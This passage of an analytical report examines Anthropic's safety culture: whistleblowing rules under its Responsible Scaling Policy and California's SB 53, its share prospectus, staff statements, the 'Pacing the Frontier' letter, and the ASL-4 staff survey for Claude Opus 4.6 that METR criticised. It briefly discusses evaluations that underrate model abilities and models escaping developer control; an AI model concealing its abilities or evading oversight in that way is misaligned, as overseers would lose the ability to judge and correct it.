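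What counts as a breach also keeps changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Its main sections cover a safety roadmap, the risk reports the company must write, what it may remove from them before publication, and outside review. Some breaches would be easy to identify, such as a report that came out late or without the required review. Others depend on judgement. If a risk report concludes that the danger is low and an employee finds the reasoning poor, an investigator could reasonably decide that she disagrees with the report but nobody broke a rule. Her case would be stronger if she could show that the report's writers knew a statement in it was misleading.

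Limiting a reporting system in this way makes sense. An investigator can establish whether a test ran, but not whether Anthropic should exist or how fast it should move. If every disagreement about strategy became a formal case, serious breaches might be overlooked. Still, the resignations over safety at Anthropic suggest that some of the most serious concerns are about the company's direction, and employees can raise those only through informal channels.

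The policy also does not cover other misconduct. Anthropic told outsiders that separate policies cover other violations of law, and AIWI noted in December 2025 that the company had not published them. For people outside the company, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a form for reporting security vulnerabilities, paid bounties for finding them and an email address for users who notice safety problems.

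### Published reports and disclosed lapses

Anthropic does not appear to have published regular figures on how many reports it receives under the policy or on their outcomes. AIWI wrote in December 2025 that the company had informally shared some information about use of the system during a review of the RSP with METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. AIWI wanted Anthropic to do this regularly, and said the company would have been the first AI company in the world to publish both usage and outcomes had it done so.

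The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret. If Anthropic announced that it had received none in a year, it could be because nobody broke the RSP, because staff settle everything on Slack, or because they don't trust the hotline. AIWI suggests more informative measures, including the share of reporters who stay anonymous, the rate of retaliation and whether reporters were satisfied with the process. If nearly everyone stayed anonymous, that would suggest staff were afraid. These figures would be even more useful to an employee deciding whether to use the hotline than to an outsider.

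When Anthropic published version 2 of the RSP in October 2024, it reported that it had fallen short of the letter of the rules in several places during the first year. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It had been unclear about how and where to record changes to its placeholder evaluations, the provisional tests it used until better ones existed. In some tests, it might have got slightly better performance from the models by using standard techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic said that these lapses posed minimal risk.

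The three-day delay is trivial, but someone had to be tracking the dates to notice it, and the company could easily have said nothing. The remark about performance matters more, because a test that underrates a model can make an unsafe model look safe. None of the lapses amounted to skipping an evaluation outright. But Anthropic chose what to disclose and judged the risk itself, and it did not say whether an employee's report had revealed any of the lapses. The disclosure is therefore decent evidence of careful record-keeping but provides little evidence about the reporting system.

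### What California's law adds

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets whistleblower duties for developers of the most powerful AI models. The strictest apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold Anthropic passed long ago. Dario Amodei counts the company's support for the law among the costly things it has done for safety, and says Anthropic argued for a stronger version.

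| | Anthropic's policy | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can report | All employees and board members, and probably some partners | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Subject | Breaches of the RSP | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency chapter |
| Recipients | The RSO or another senior leader | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem |
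| Board | Quarterly updates, and prompt notice of substantiated material risks | Disclosures and responses go to officers and directors at least quarterly, except to anyone accused |
| Public | Notice is optional | From 2027, a yearly report by the Attorney General with anonymised totals |

The law covers fewer people than the policy. A researcher who runs safety tests is very likely a "covered employee", but an engineer on the sales software who happens to see the copied results file probably isn't. She keeps her rights under California's older whistleblower statute, which protects employees in general who report violations of law, but she doesn't get the special protections of SB 53. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions.

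SB 53 covers more than Anthropic's policy in one respect, because an employee can report a danger even if nobody has broken a rule. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that escapes its developer's control. A researcher who thinks the RSP would let a model with a particular dangerous ability go on sale might have a case under SB 53 that she lacks under Anthropic's policy. Someone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast would have trouble pointing to a "specific and substantial" danger.

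The law also requires the company to let covered employees report anonymously, and to update them every month on the investigation and on what it has done. Monthly updates are valuable to someone worried about a launch that is twelve days away, but they may still come too late. The company must also tell covered employees about their rights, either with a permanent notice at the workplace and an equivalent one for remote staff, or in writing at least once a year. With so many recent hires at the company, many people wouldn't otherwise know about these rights.

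The policy and SB 53 differ most on retaliation. Suppose the researcher reports the missing test and her manager then takes her off the next project. Under the policy, she can complain to the company. Under SB 53, she can go to court, where she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. Anthropic would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have moved her anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. It can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and in deciding this it must consider whether other employees would be frightened into silence.

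Skipping an evaluation might not break the law. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" in addition to the RSP. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticised it as a weaker document with no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the exchange, in which Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. If the RSP requires a test and the compliance framework doesn't, skipping the test breaks a company rule but perhaps not the law. The researcher would then have to argue that skipping it created a catastrophic risk, which she could hardly know before somebody ran the test.

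The statute makes this worse because it mostly requires a developer to describe "how" it approaches each subject, such as assessing its models or protecting them from theft. A company that writes a vague framework can easily comply with it. AIWI raised a related doubt in December. Anthropic treats internal reports of RSP breaches as legally protected from retaliation, but AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic was relying on.

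Lawmakers also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $1 million every eight minutes, so the fine would not deter the company, though a public lawsuit by the Attorney General might. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still called the law a step forward because it protects internal reports and makes companies tell staff about their rights.

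From 2027, the Attorney General's yearly report will include the first official numbers on such disclosures. It will combine the reports from covered employees that the Attorney General has reviewed, so readers may not learn how many came from Anthropic. It will exclude reports that employees make only inside a company.

### The share prospectus on culture and staff

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed its S-1, the document a company gives the SEC before selling shares to the public. In their letter to shareholders, the founders call Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They say devotion to the mission is a competitive advantage that helps the company attract talented people. They also point out that all seven of them are still there, which is unusual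 in the industry.

The S-1 also warns that competitive pressure, the departure of senior people or very fast growth could draw Anthropic away from its mission and undermine the culture it regards as critical to its success, according to newmoney's Greek business report *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. These pressures would probably make speaking up harder too. However, the culture in this warning is loyalty to the mission, and loyal employees may still not want to hear that the mission is going wrong.

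The S-1 gives employees one formal power. They will receive Class E shares, which have no economic value and carry votes only on certain limited matters. The founders won't receive any. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that an employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many ordinary shares she has pledged to charity, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This gives employees a collective voice in who controls the company, but the votes favour those who have pledged many shares, probably many of them early employees. Recent hires will have few votes. The power to overrule the trust together with the founders also doesn't help an employee who disagrees with the founders.

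### What it says about safety

Several warnings in the S-1 bear on whether Anthropic would act on a concern in time. Anthropic says that its models could develop so fast that it fails to put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI's contribution to its own research could take progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee getting them right. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that staff may discover a model's new abilities only after customers are using it.

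Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and read the S-1 closely, says that the company's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If he has read it correctly, a researcher who asks the company to slow that work for safety reasons is asking it to give up what it has told investors it needs to survive. She may still be right, and her managers may still listen, but they could cite the S-1 as a reason to refuse.

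Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The S-1 does differ in tone from Dario Amodei's 2022 memo, in which he put a number on the chance of catastrophe. But Anthropic tells investors in the S-1 that the technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else. That fits the purpose of a prospectus, which is to inform buyers of shares.

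### Statements made under liability

Under US securities law, investors who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false or misleading statement, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the officers who signed it can also be liable, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. The State of AI argues that this changes the meaning of Anthropic's warnings, because talking about existential risk used to be good for its image and now has legal consequences.

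The argument is right about the liability, but the law also encourages companies to list more risks. A company that fails to warn of a danger may pay a great deal in a lawsuit, while nobody wins one because a company warned of a danger that never came. Congress shields listed companies from many lawsuits over their forecasts but excluded initial public offerings from that protection, which gives a company going public even more reason to list everything that could go wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, saying that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's list takes up 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, while SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250, about 15%. Anthropic may be more candid, but it may also have more to worry about or more cautious lawyers.

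The warning about culture is weak evidence that the culture is in trouble, because lawyers would probably have included it for any company that had grown as fast as Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes a similar sentence about the mission: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

US courts usually treat phrases such as "deeply values-driven" as puffery, meaning talk too vague for an investor to rely on, so the founders can write them with little legal risk. The same goes for the "low-ego, truth-seeking environment" that the S-1 lists among the company's advantages. These phrases deserve about as much weight as they would on a recruitment page.

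Liability adds the most credibility to statements that are specific and checkable, such as the headcount of about 5,300 or the rules for electing the board. If Anthropic had written that every model it put on sale in 2026 had first gone through all the evaluations the RSP requires, that would be strong evidence, because the company could be liable if it were false. The safety statements that the press has quoted from the S-1 are mostly about what could happen.

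A warning that something "could" happen may still mislead investors if it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had found a flaw that exposed users' data but left its general warnings about privacy and security unchanged. If Anthropic's managers already knew in October 2026 that its models had outpaced its safety measures, a warning that this could happen might mislead investors. The researchers who run the tests would be best placed to know. SB 53 similarly forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

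Once a company's shares trade publicly, federal law forbids it to retaliate against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, either to a superior or to the SEC. This would protect a researcher who reported a safety claim in the prospectus that she knew was false, even if the claim had nothing to do with a breach of the RSP. The SEC also pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties of more than $1 million. This gives some insiders a financial reason to report, which critics can cite to question their motives. The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that a stronger federal protection, which includes double back pay, covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells her manager first, as Anthropic would presumably prefer, doesn't have that protection until she also reports to the SEC.

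## What current staff say publicly, and what staff surveys record

Few employees who worry about Anthropic's work will ever call a hotline or write to the Attorney General. Some post their views on social media under their own names, and many more answer questions from the company. This evidence helps balance the accounts of former employees, but current staff have jobs, and often unvested shares, to protect.

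### Evan Hubinger's reply

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger also said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and was not clearly on track to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

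Hubinger's admission about the plan is the most useful part for an outsider. He leads the work that would produce such a plan, so he would know if there were one. The claim is specific enough for a colleague to contradict, and it was unhelpful to his employer a few weeks before a share sale. It is among the best insider testimony about Anthropic, though it is more about the state of the science than the state of the company. He did not say that he had asked the leaders for something and been refused.

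Hubinger presented the 10% as his personal view, and nobody can check it, but it isn't unusual in his field. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, and at 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate is somewhat bleaker because it covers only the next ten years. He also wasn't contradicting his chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had told Axios the year before that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

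His "we" is less reliable. He can't know the beliefs of thousands of colleagues, most of whom had joined since the end of 2024, and he may have meant his own team or the senior researchers. The claim of "trying its best" is too vague to test, and anyone who stays at the company probably has to believe something like it. It is slightly more credible than it would be on a recruitment page, because he made it in the same sentence as a damaging admission.

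According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), commentators widely treated the reply as either a terrible communications gaffe or calculated fear marketing before the listing. Most likely, Hubinger wrote what he thought and nobody in the communications department saw it first, which is a better sign of openness than an approved statement would have been. The marketing theory has some force, since a buyer may hear "this could kill everyone" as "this is very powerful", but a company that wanted to sell shares would hardly have asked its head of alignment science to announce that it had no plan. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for its offering in June, and lawyers usually want staff to say as little as possible between such a filing and the sale.

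Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger and the lack of a plan, but disagreed about whether someone who believes these things should keep working at Anthropic. Stanciuc calls the situation a trap, because each company fears that stopping would give the lead to whichever rival worries least.

### Samuel Marks and the view from the middle

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also recommended Coxon's thread to his readers, in a post he marked as personal. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that they continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe less responsible rivals would otherwise develop it first. He said researchers have methods that can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but nothing that robustly aligns them. The plan, he wrote, insofar as there was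 one, was to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

Marks also wrote that, in general, the more senior an employee is, the more concerned that person is. He gave no figures, and he was describing AI developers as a whole, most of which he knows from outside. At NASA, engineers knew something that the mission managers did not, and their warning failed to reach them. If Marks is right, Anthropic's leaders already share the general fear of AI, so staff don't need to convey it to them. The obstacles to acting on it would be the commercial pressure and the race that Marks describes, which a better reporting system can't remove. News of a particular fault, such as a badly run test, still has to reach the leaders.

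He ended by saying he stays because he hopes his safety research will make the worst outcomes less likely. People who work on safety at AI companies often give this defence, and it is more cautious than Amol Avasare's praise of the culture on Rachitsky's podcast. Marks defends his own job but leaves open whether Anthropic is behaving well. His view also doesn't commit him to supporting the company's current pace. "Many AI developer staff desperately want to slow down", he wrote, to work out how to build AI more safely.

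### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

As evidence, Marks pointed to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that he and Hubinger had both signed. Employees of the leading AI companies published it on 28 July 2026. They warned that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that competition keeps companies and countries from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

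The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is why so many people could sign, since a person can want the ability to slow down without having decided when to use it. The Decoder points out that the signatories disagree among themselves. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the letter was too mild, especially its opening, which says that a better future with AI "is not guaranteed", when many experts think there is a serious chance that AI will destroy civilisation.

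Anthropic staff were the largest group of signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list saved to GitHub on the first day, has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures the next day, and Willison reported 1,324 a few days later.

The share of Anthropic's staff who signed is harder to work out. Andrew Trask, whose count Mowshowitz reprints, found 546 Anthropic signatures on the evening of 28 July and divided them by the 5,567 employees on LinkedIn, which gives 9.8%. The same method gave 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its DeepMind laboratory. LinkedIn probably overstates Anthropic's size, since the company reported only about 5,300 employees two months later. If headcount grew steadily from about 2,500 in mid-February to 5,300, it was about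 4,500 in late July, and about 12% of staff had signed. More people signed afterwards, so the final share was probably a little higher.

An Anthropic employee was therefore about three times as likely to sign as an OpenAI employee. Signing was easy at Anthropic, because Amodei and several co-founders signed and the company announced its support. But OpenAI also endorsed the letter, and its chief scientist and chief research officer signed, so official approval can't explain the whole gap. Concern about the pace of AI is probably more common at Anthropic, which is unsurprising, since the company recruits people who care about safety.

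The other 88% may disagree with the letter, but they may also never have seen it, dislike petitions or distrust the US government. The list also includes 267 anonymous signatures, almost a quarter of the total, dozens of them from Anthropic. The anonymous signers at Anthropic are unlikely to have feared their boss's reaction, since he had signed the letter himself. They may have worried about strangers on the internet or a future employer.

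Seventy people added comments, and those from Anthropic staff are more revealing than the letter. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team, wrote that safety teams at AI companies have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks, and that at some point they will "hit problems we need more time to solve". Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining, wrote that the models do more of the work every month and that this has significantly sped up progress, though he isn't sure where it will stop. Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but he had seen it pressure companies to cut corners on safety. Grace Atwood complained that safety across the industry gets well-intentioned attention for a moment, and then everyone goes back to racing.

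Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager on the operations staff, said that companies are trying to build things smarter than people without knowing how to keep them under human control. She called this "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Francesca Surraco wrote that the risks are too serious to leave to voluntary commitments by the industry. Anthropic's RSP is largely a voluntary commitment, so her statement implies that her employer's main safety policy isn't enough.

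Perez's comment bears most directly on whether Anthropic can act on a concern, because he runs a safety team and would know first-hand about the shortage he described. Daniela Amodei had told the Stanford students that safety and sales now conflict over timing. Perez described the same conflict as someone who has to finish the work before the launch.

### Freedom to post

Hubinger and Marks, who both lead teams at Anthropic, wrote that AI might kill everybody while the company was preparing one of the largest share sales in history. At most companies, a manager who wrote this about the industry's product would probably be fired. Anthropic's senior researchers can evidently voice a general fear of AI in public. Posting can also take a concern to people whom no internal channel reaches. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that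 Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development.

However, Anthropic's leaders share the fear these employees expressed. Amodei has given a higher estimate of the risk than Hubinger did, so an employee who says that AI might be catastrophic is repeating what the chief executive says in interviews. Public candour about risk also supports Anthropic's reputation as the careful company, which gives its leaders a reason to tolerate it even when they dislike the wording.

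Objecting to a particular decision in public is much harder. Suppose a researcher thinks Anthropic tested a new model for nine days when it needed a month. To make her case on X, she would have to reveal test results, dates and what colleagues said in meetings, which her confidentiality agreement presumably forbids. She would also be accusing close colleagues. None of the posts and comments quoted above names a decision at Anthropic that its author opposed. Marks wrote about "AI developers", Atwood about the industry, and Hubinger said Anthropic was doing its best.

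The people who post most boldly also have the least to fear. Someone who leads alignment research at a top lab could probably find another job within a week, but a support agent hired in June could not. A wider range of people signed the letter, including a recruiter and several sales staff who gave their names, but the company had endorsed it.

It is also unclear what happened to Hubinger and Marks after their posts. The news reports appeared within about two days, and Anthropic had not responded to ETV Bharat's source by then. The public record would be the same whether Anthropic reprimanded them, quietly asked them to clear future posts with the lawyers, or Amodei sent them a friendly message.

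### What staff expect from AI

A survey can reach staff who don't post publicly, if enough of them answer. The largest published poll of Anthropic's staff is about what they expect from AI. The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, questioned 1,334 employees, a little over a quarter of the workforce, between 9 and 12 August 2026. Later that month, the polling company Morning Consult put comparable questions to 10,980 US adults. The Institute published the results as *The AI Expectations Gap*. The figures below come from NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* and an Italian report, TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

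| Question | Anthropic staff | US adults | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% | NDTV |
| AI will carry out a research study on its own by 2027 | about 90% | 38% | TecnoAndroid |
| Today's AI can already design, run and publish a study as a qualified professional would | about 25% | about 25% | TecnoAndroid |
| Average share of one's own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 75% | 28% (workers only) | NDTV |
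| AI will never manage a given task | at most 2% | 19% to 40%, depending on the task | TecnoAndroid |

In a newsletter that October, Mowshowitz wrote that 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027. He did not describe the sample or give the question's wording. He was probably quoting the same poll with an earlier deadline. If so, about a third of the staff expected the discovery between 2028 and 2030. The published question seems to have been about AI in general, so "Claude" may be his shorthand. Mowshowitz thought the figure should have been above 95% and found it crazy that so many employees disagreed.

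TecnoAndroid points out a conflict of interest, since Anthropic sells Claude in a market where a company's value depends on what people expect AI to do. Staff who own shares gain if the public agrees with them. But the two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do today and disagreed about how fast it will improve. If the staff had simply been boasting, they would probably have exaggerated its current abilities too.

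On safety culture, the poll mainly shows how alike the staff think. This fits the Washington Post's account of beliefs that pass as obvious inside the company, and it comes from the direct answers of a much larger group. Hardly anyone said that AI would never manage one of the tasks, so an employee who thinks the company is overestimating its technology will have few allies. One who thinks the technology is dangerous because it is improving so quickly will find colleagues who agree about the speed, but they may conclude instead that the company should hurry. The staff also expected the company itself to change a great deal, with 95% saying that its headcount would grow within a year.

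### How engineers use Claude

In August 2025, Anthropic studied how its own engineers used AI. According to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025), the researchers surveyed 132 engineers, interviewed 53 people at length and analysed data on the use of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The engineers said they got more done, could take on tasks outside their usual expertise, and could fully hand over up to 20% of their work to Claude, mostly the tedious parts.

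Many of them also feared losing the skill of writing and criticising code. One said that coming to work felt like trying "to put myself out of a job". In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that some engineers worried about becoming less able to supervise Claude's work, and that some worked less with colleagues than before.

Two of these findings concern safety culture, though Anthropic's researchers did not set out to study it. Engineers who lose the skill of criticising code will notice fewer problems and so report fewer. And people who take a question to Claude instead of a colleague have fewer of the casual conversations in which someone says that a result looks odd. In the earlier example of the skipped evaluation, the researcher began with such a conversation, asking the head of testing about it at lunch.

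The sample was small, with only 132 engineers, and they were talking to researchers from their own company. That would normally push the answers towards praise for Claude, which makes the complaints more credible. Anthropic also published these complaints about its own product. The study predates most of the growth in headcount and most of the shift to code written by Claude. Supervision had become much more important by September 2026, when Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to the codebase.

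### Could Claude replace a junior researcher?

The most consequential staff survey had 16 respondents. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to judge whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher, a grade the company calls L4. A model that could might speed up AI development dangerously and would need stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 4 or ASL-4. The system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already included an "internal model use survey". Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer rule out the danger, so the company relied mainly on asking its staff.

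METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is the most detailed outside account of the survey. METR obtained the questions and some details of how Anthropic handled the answers. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4 within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

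All 16 people would have chosen that option whether they all privately thought there was a 45% chance or a 1% chance, and either way the result would have looked like unanimous reassurance. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted those five by direct message and explained in the system card that they had been forecasting an easier or a different threshold, or were less impressed by the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly said so. Anthropic told METR this in correspondence and said that the person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that the public wording was inaccurate, and that Anthropic should have reported 15 people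 below 50% after follow-up and one who did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report and produced a second version of its review on that basis.

Going back to a respondent who seems to have misread a question is sensible, but Anthropic checked only the five worrying answers. Some of the other 11 respondents may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the real one. The follow-up could therefore reduce the number of worrying answers but not increase it. Employees might also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed these five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

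The survey's framing was biased in the same direction. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and respondents read in its first line that it was one of the main inputs on whether to rule ASL-4 in or out. So they knew that a high answer could mean stricter safeguards, and the work those involve, for a model that was nearly ready. The table with the key question asked for abilities of an L4 "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the framing, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor issues, and the coarse answer options as a significant one.

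METR also doubted that people can judge such things about their own work, because experienced programmers in a trial it ran in 2025 believed that AI tools had sped them up by about 20% when the tools had slowed them down by about 19%.

METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own evaluations and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It objected that Anthropic's evidence did not establish the conclusion. METR was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though Anthropic did not do so and removed nothing from the text.

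In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" to the use of a staff survey for this purpose. He still thought the company was right to release the model. He was more worried about the next ones, because he thought the process for clearing models was breaking down and was not on track to give the right answer for Opus 5.

The episode is a rare case where outsiders can follow a worrying opinion through the company. Five employees gave an answer that pointed to danger. Within days or weeks it reached the people assessing the model, who took it seriously enough to write back. The system card mentioned these follow-ups, but the conclusion barely reflected the original answer. Until an outside reviewer objected, one respondent was counted in a unanimous result that this person had never confirmed. Nobody seems to have acted in bad faith. The team had a launch ahead and asked only the doubters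 to explain their answers, which is a common way for an organisation to lose a warning.

By the autumn there was a less subjective measure of the same thing. NDTV mentions a separate report in which Anthropic said the share of junior people among its technical hires had fallen sharply as AI agents took on more work. Models later than Opus 4.6 may account for much of that fall, so it doesn't prove the 16 respondents wrong. But a company's hiring decisions are better evidence than a multiple-choice question whose lowest answer was "less than 50%".

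### Whether staff feel safe objecting

The published results of these surveys cover forecasts, productivity and the abilities of models, so outsiders can't learn from them whether employees feel safe objecting to a decision. The internal surveys that Amodei mentioned to Patel do record staff concerns, but Anthropic does not appear to publish the answers.

Outside organisations have mostly assessed the rules. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) contained 34 questions for AI developers, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, gives the answers to a panel of experts who evaluate each company. Companies have to say, for example, whether their policy covers credible safety concerns about conduct that breaks no specific rule, whether it forbids excluding a whistleblower from meetings,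 and whether their contracts contain clauses that could stop former employees from talking about risks. Anthropic's policy would do poorly on the first question, since it covers only breaches of the RSP.

When the Future of Life Institute asked whether Anthropic had a public policy, the company answered that its policy was not public but that it expected "to share more publicly in the near future". It published the policy in December. AIWI then assessed the text and praised much of it, but also found the gaps in coverage and reporting described earlier. Because the institute questioned the company and AIWI studied a document, neither could find out whether employees would trust the hotline.

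An outside body would need to run any survey meant to show whether staff raise their safety concerns, so that nobody at Anthropic could trace a reply. The most useful question would be about behaviour, such as "In the past year, did you have a safety concern that you didn't raise?" People can answer that more accurately than a question about how safe they feel. The results would be more useful if they separated recent hires from longer-serving staff. If, for example, 90% of those who joined before 2025 said that they had raised every concern, but only 60% of those who joined in 2026 did, the average would hide the lower rate among new staff, which matters most in a company growing this fast.

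It would also have to ask people why they kept quiet, since Morrison and Milliken found that people can stay silent because they think speaking up is futile, as well as out of fear. The public posts suggest that fear is not the main obstacle at Anthropic, at least for senior researchers. A sense of futility may be a bigger one. Marks and several of the letter's signatories think that no company can slow down alone while its rivals keep going, and an employee who believes that has little reason to ask her company to try.

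## Leaked memos and chat messages

Leaked messages can show how people at Anthropic talk when they think nobody outside is listening. Employees who post under their own names know that strangers and their own managers will read them, but people writing to colleagues on Slack usually don't expect that. Between July 2025 and September 2026, the press published two messages from Dario Amodei to his staff and reported twice on what employees were thinking and telling one another.

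Such leaks are unusual at Anthropic. Heath (2026) wrote in *Dario's big leak* that Amodei often sends employees long notes that "almost never leak", and could find only two cases by March 2026. Employees may keep the notes private out of loyalty or caution, since leakers risk losing their jobs and any unvested shares.

### Gulf money, July 2025

In a July 2025 Slack message obtained by Wired, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he accepted that this would "enrich dictators", and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The American Bazaar quotes him as adding, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are." He reasoned that the company needed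 the capital to stay competitive.

Anthropic had earlier turned down Saudi money, and Amodei had publicly argued that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the plan an ethical reversal, and Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted it with the company's image as the safety-first developer.

The message supports Amodei's claim that he speaks to staff without a filter, since he bluntly stated the main objection to his own plan. But he was explaining where the company was going, and other outlets quoted only his words. An outsider can't tell from those quotes whether anyone objected, or whether an objection could still have changed the plan.

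Nobody has said publicly who leaked the message or why. The obvious guess is that an employee who disliked the plan leaked it to continue an argument she had lost or never had the chance to make. A former employee told the Washington Post that the company responded with an investigation and a dismissal. If that account is right, it supports the message's authenticity, and everyone who heard about the dismissal knew that leaking another memo might get them fired.

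### The Pentagon memo, February and March 2026

The second leak arose from a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on being allowed "any lawful use". On 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon's deadline passed, President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the same day that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that restricts a supplier's role in military contracts. OpenAI then announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

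Within hours, Amodei sent his staff a memo. It was 1,600 words long and went to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. Fortune reported that he had apparently sent it to everyone over Slack. The Information published the memo on 4 March.

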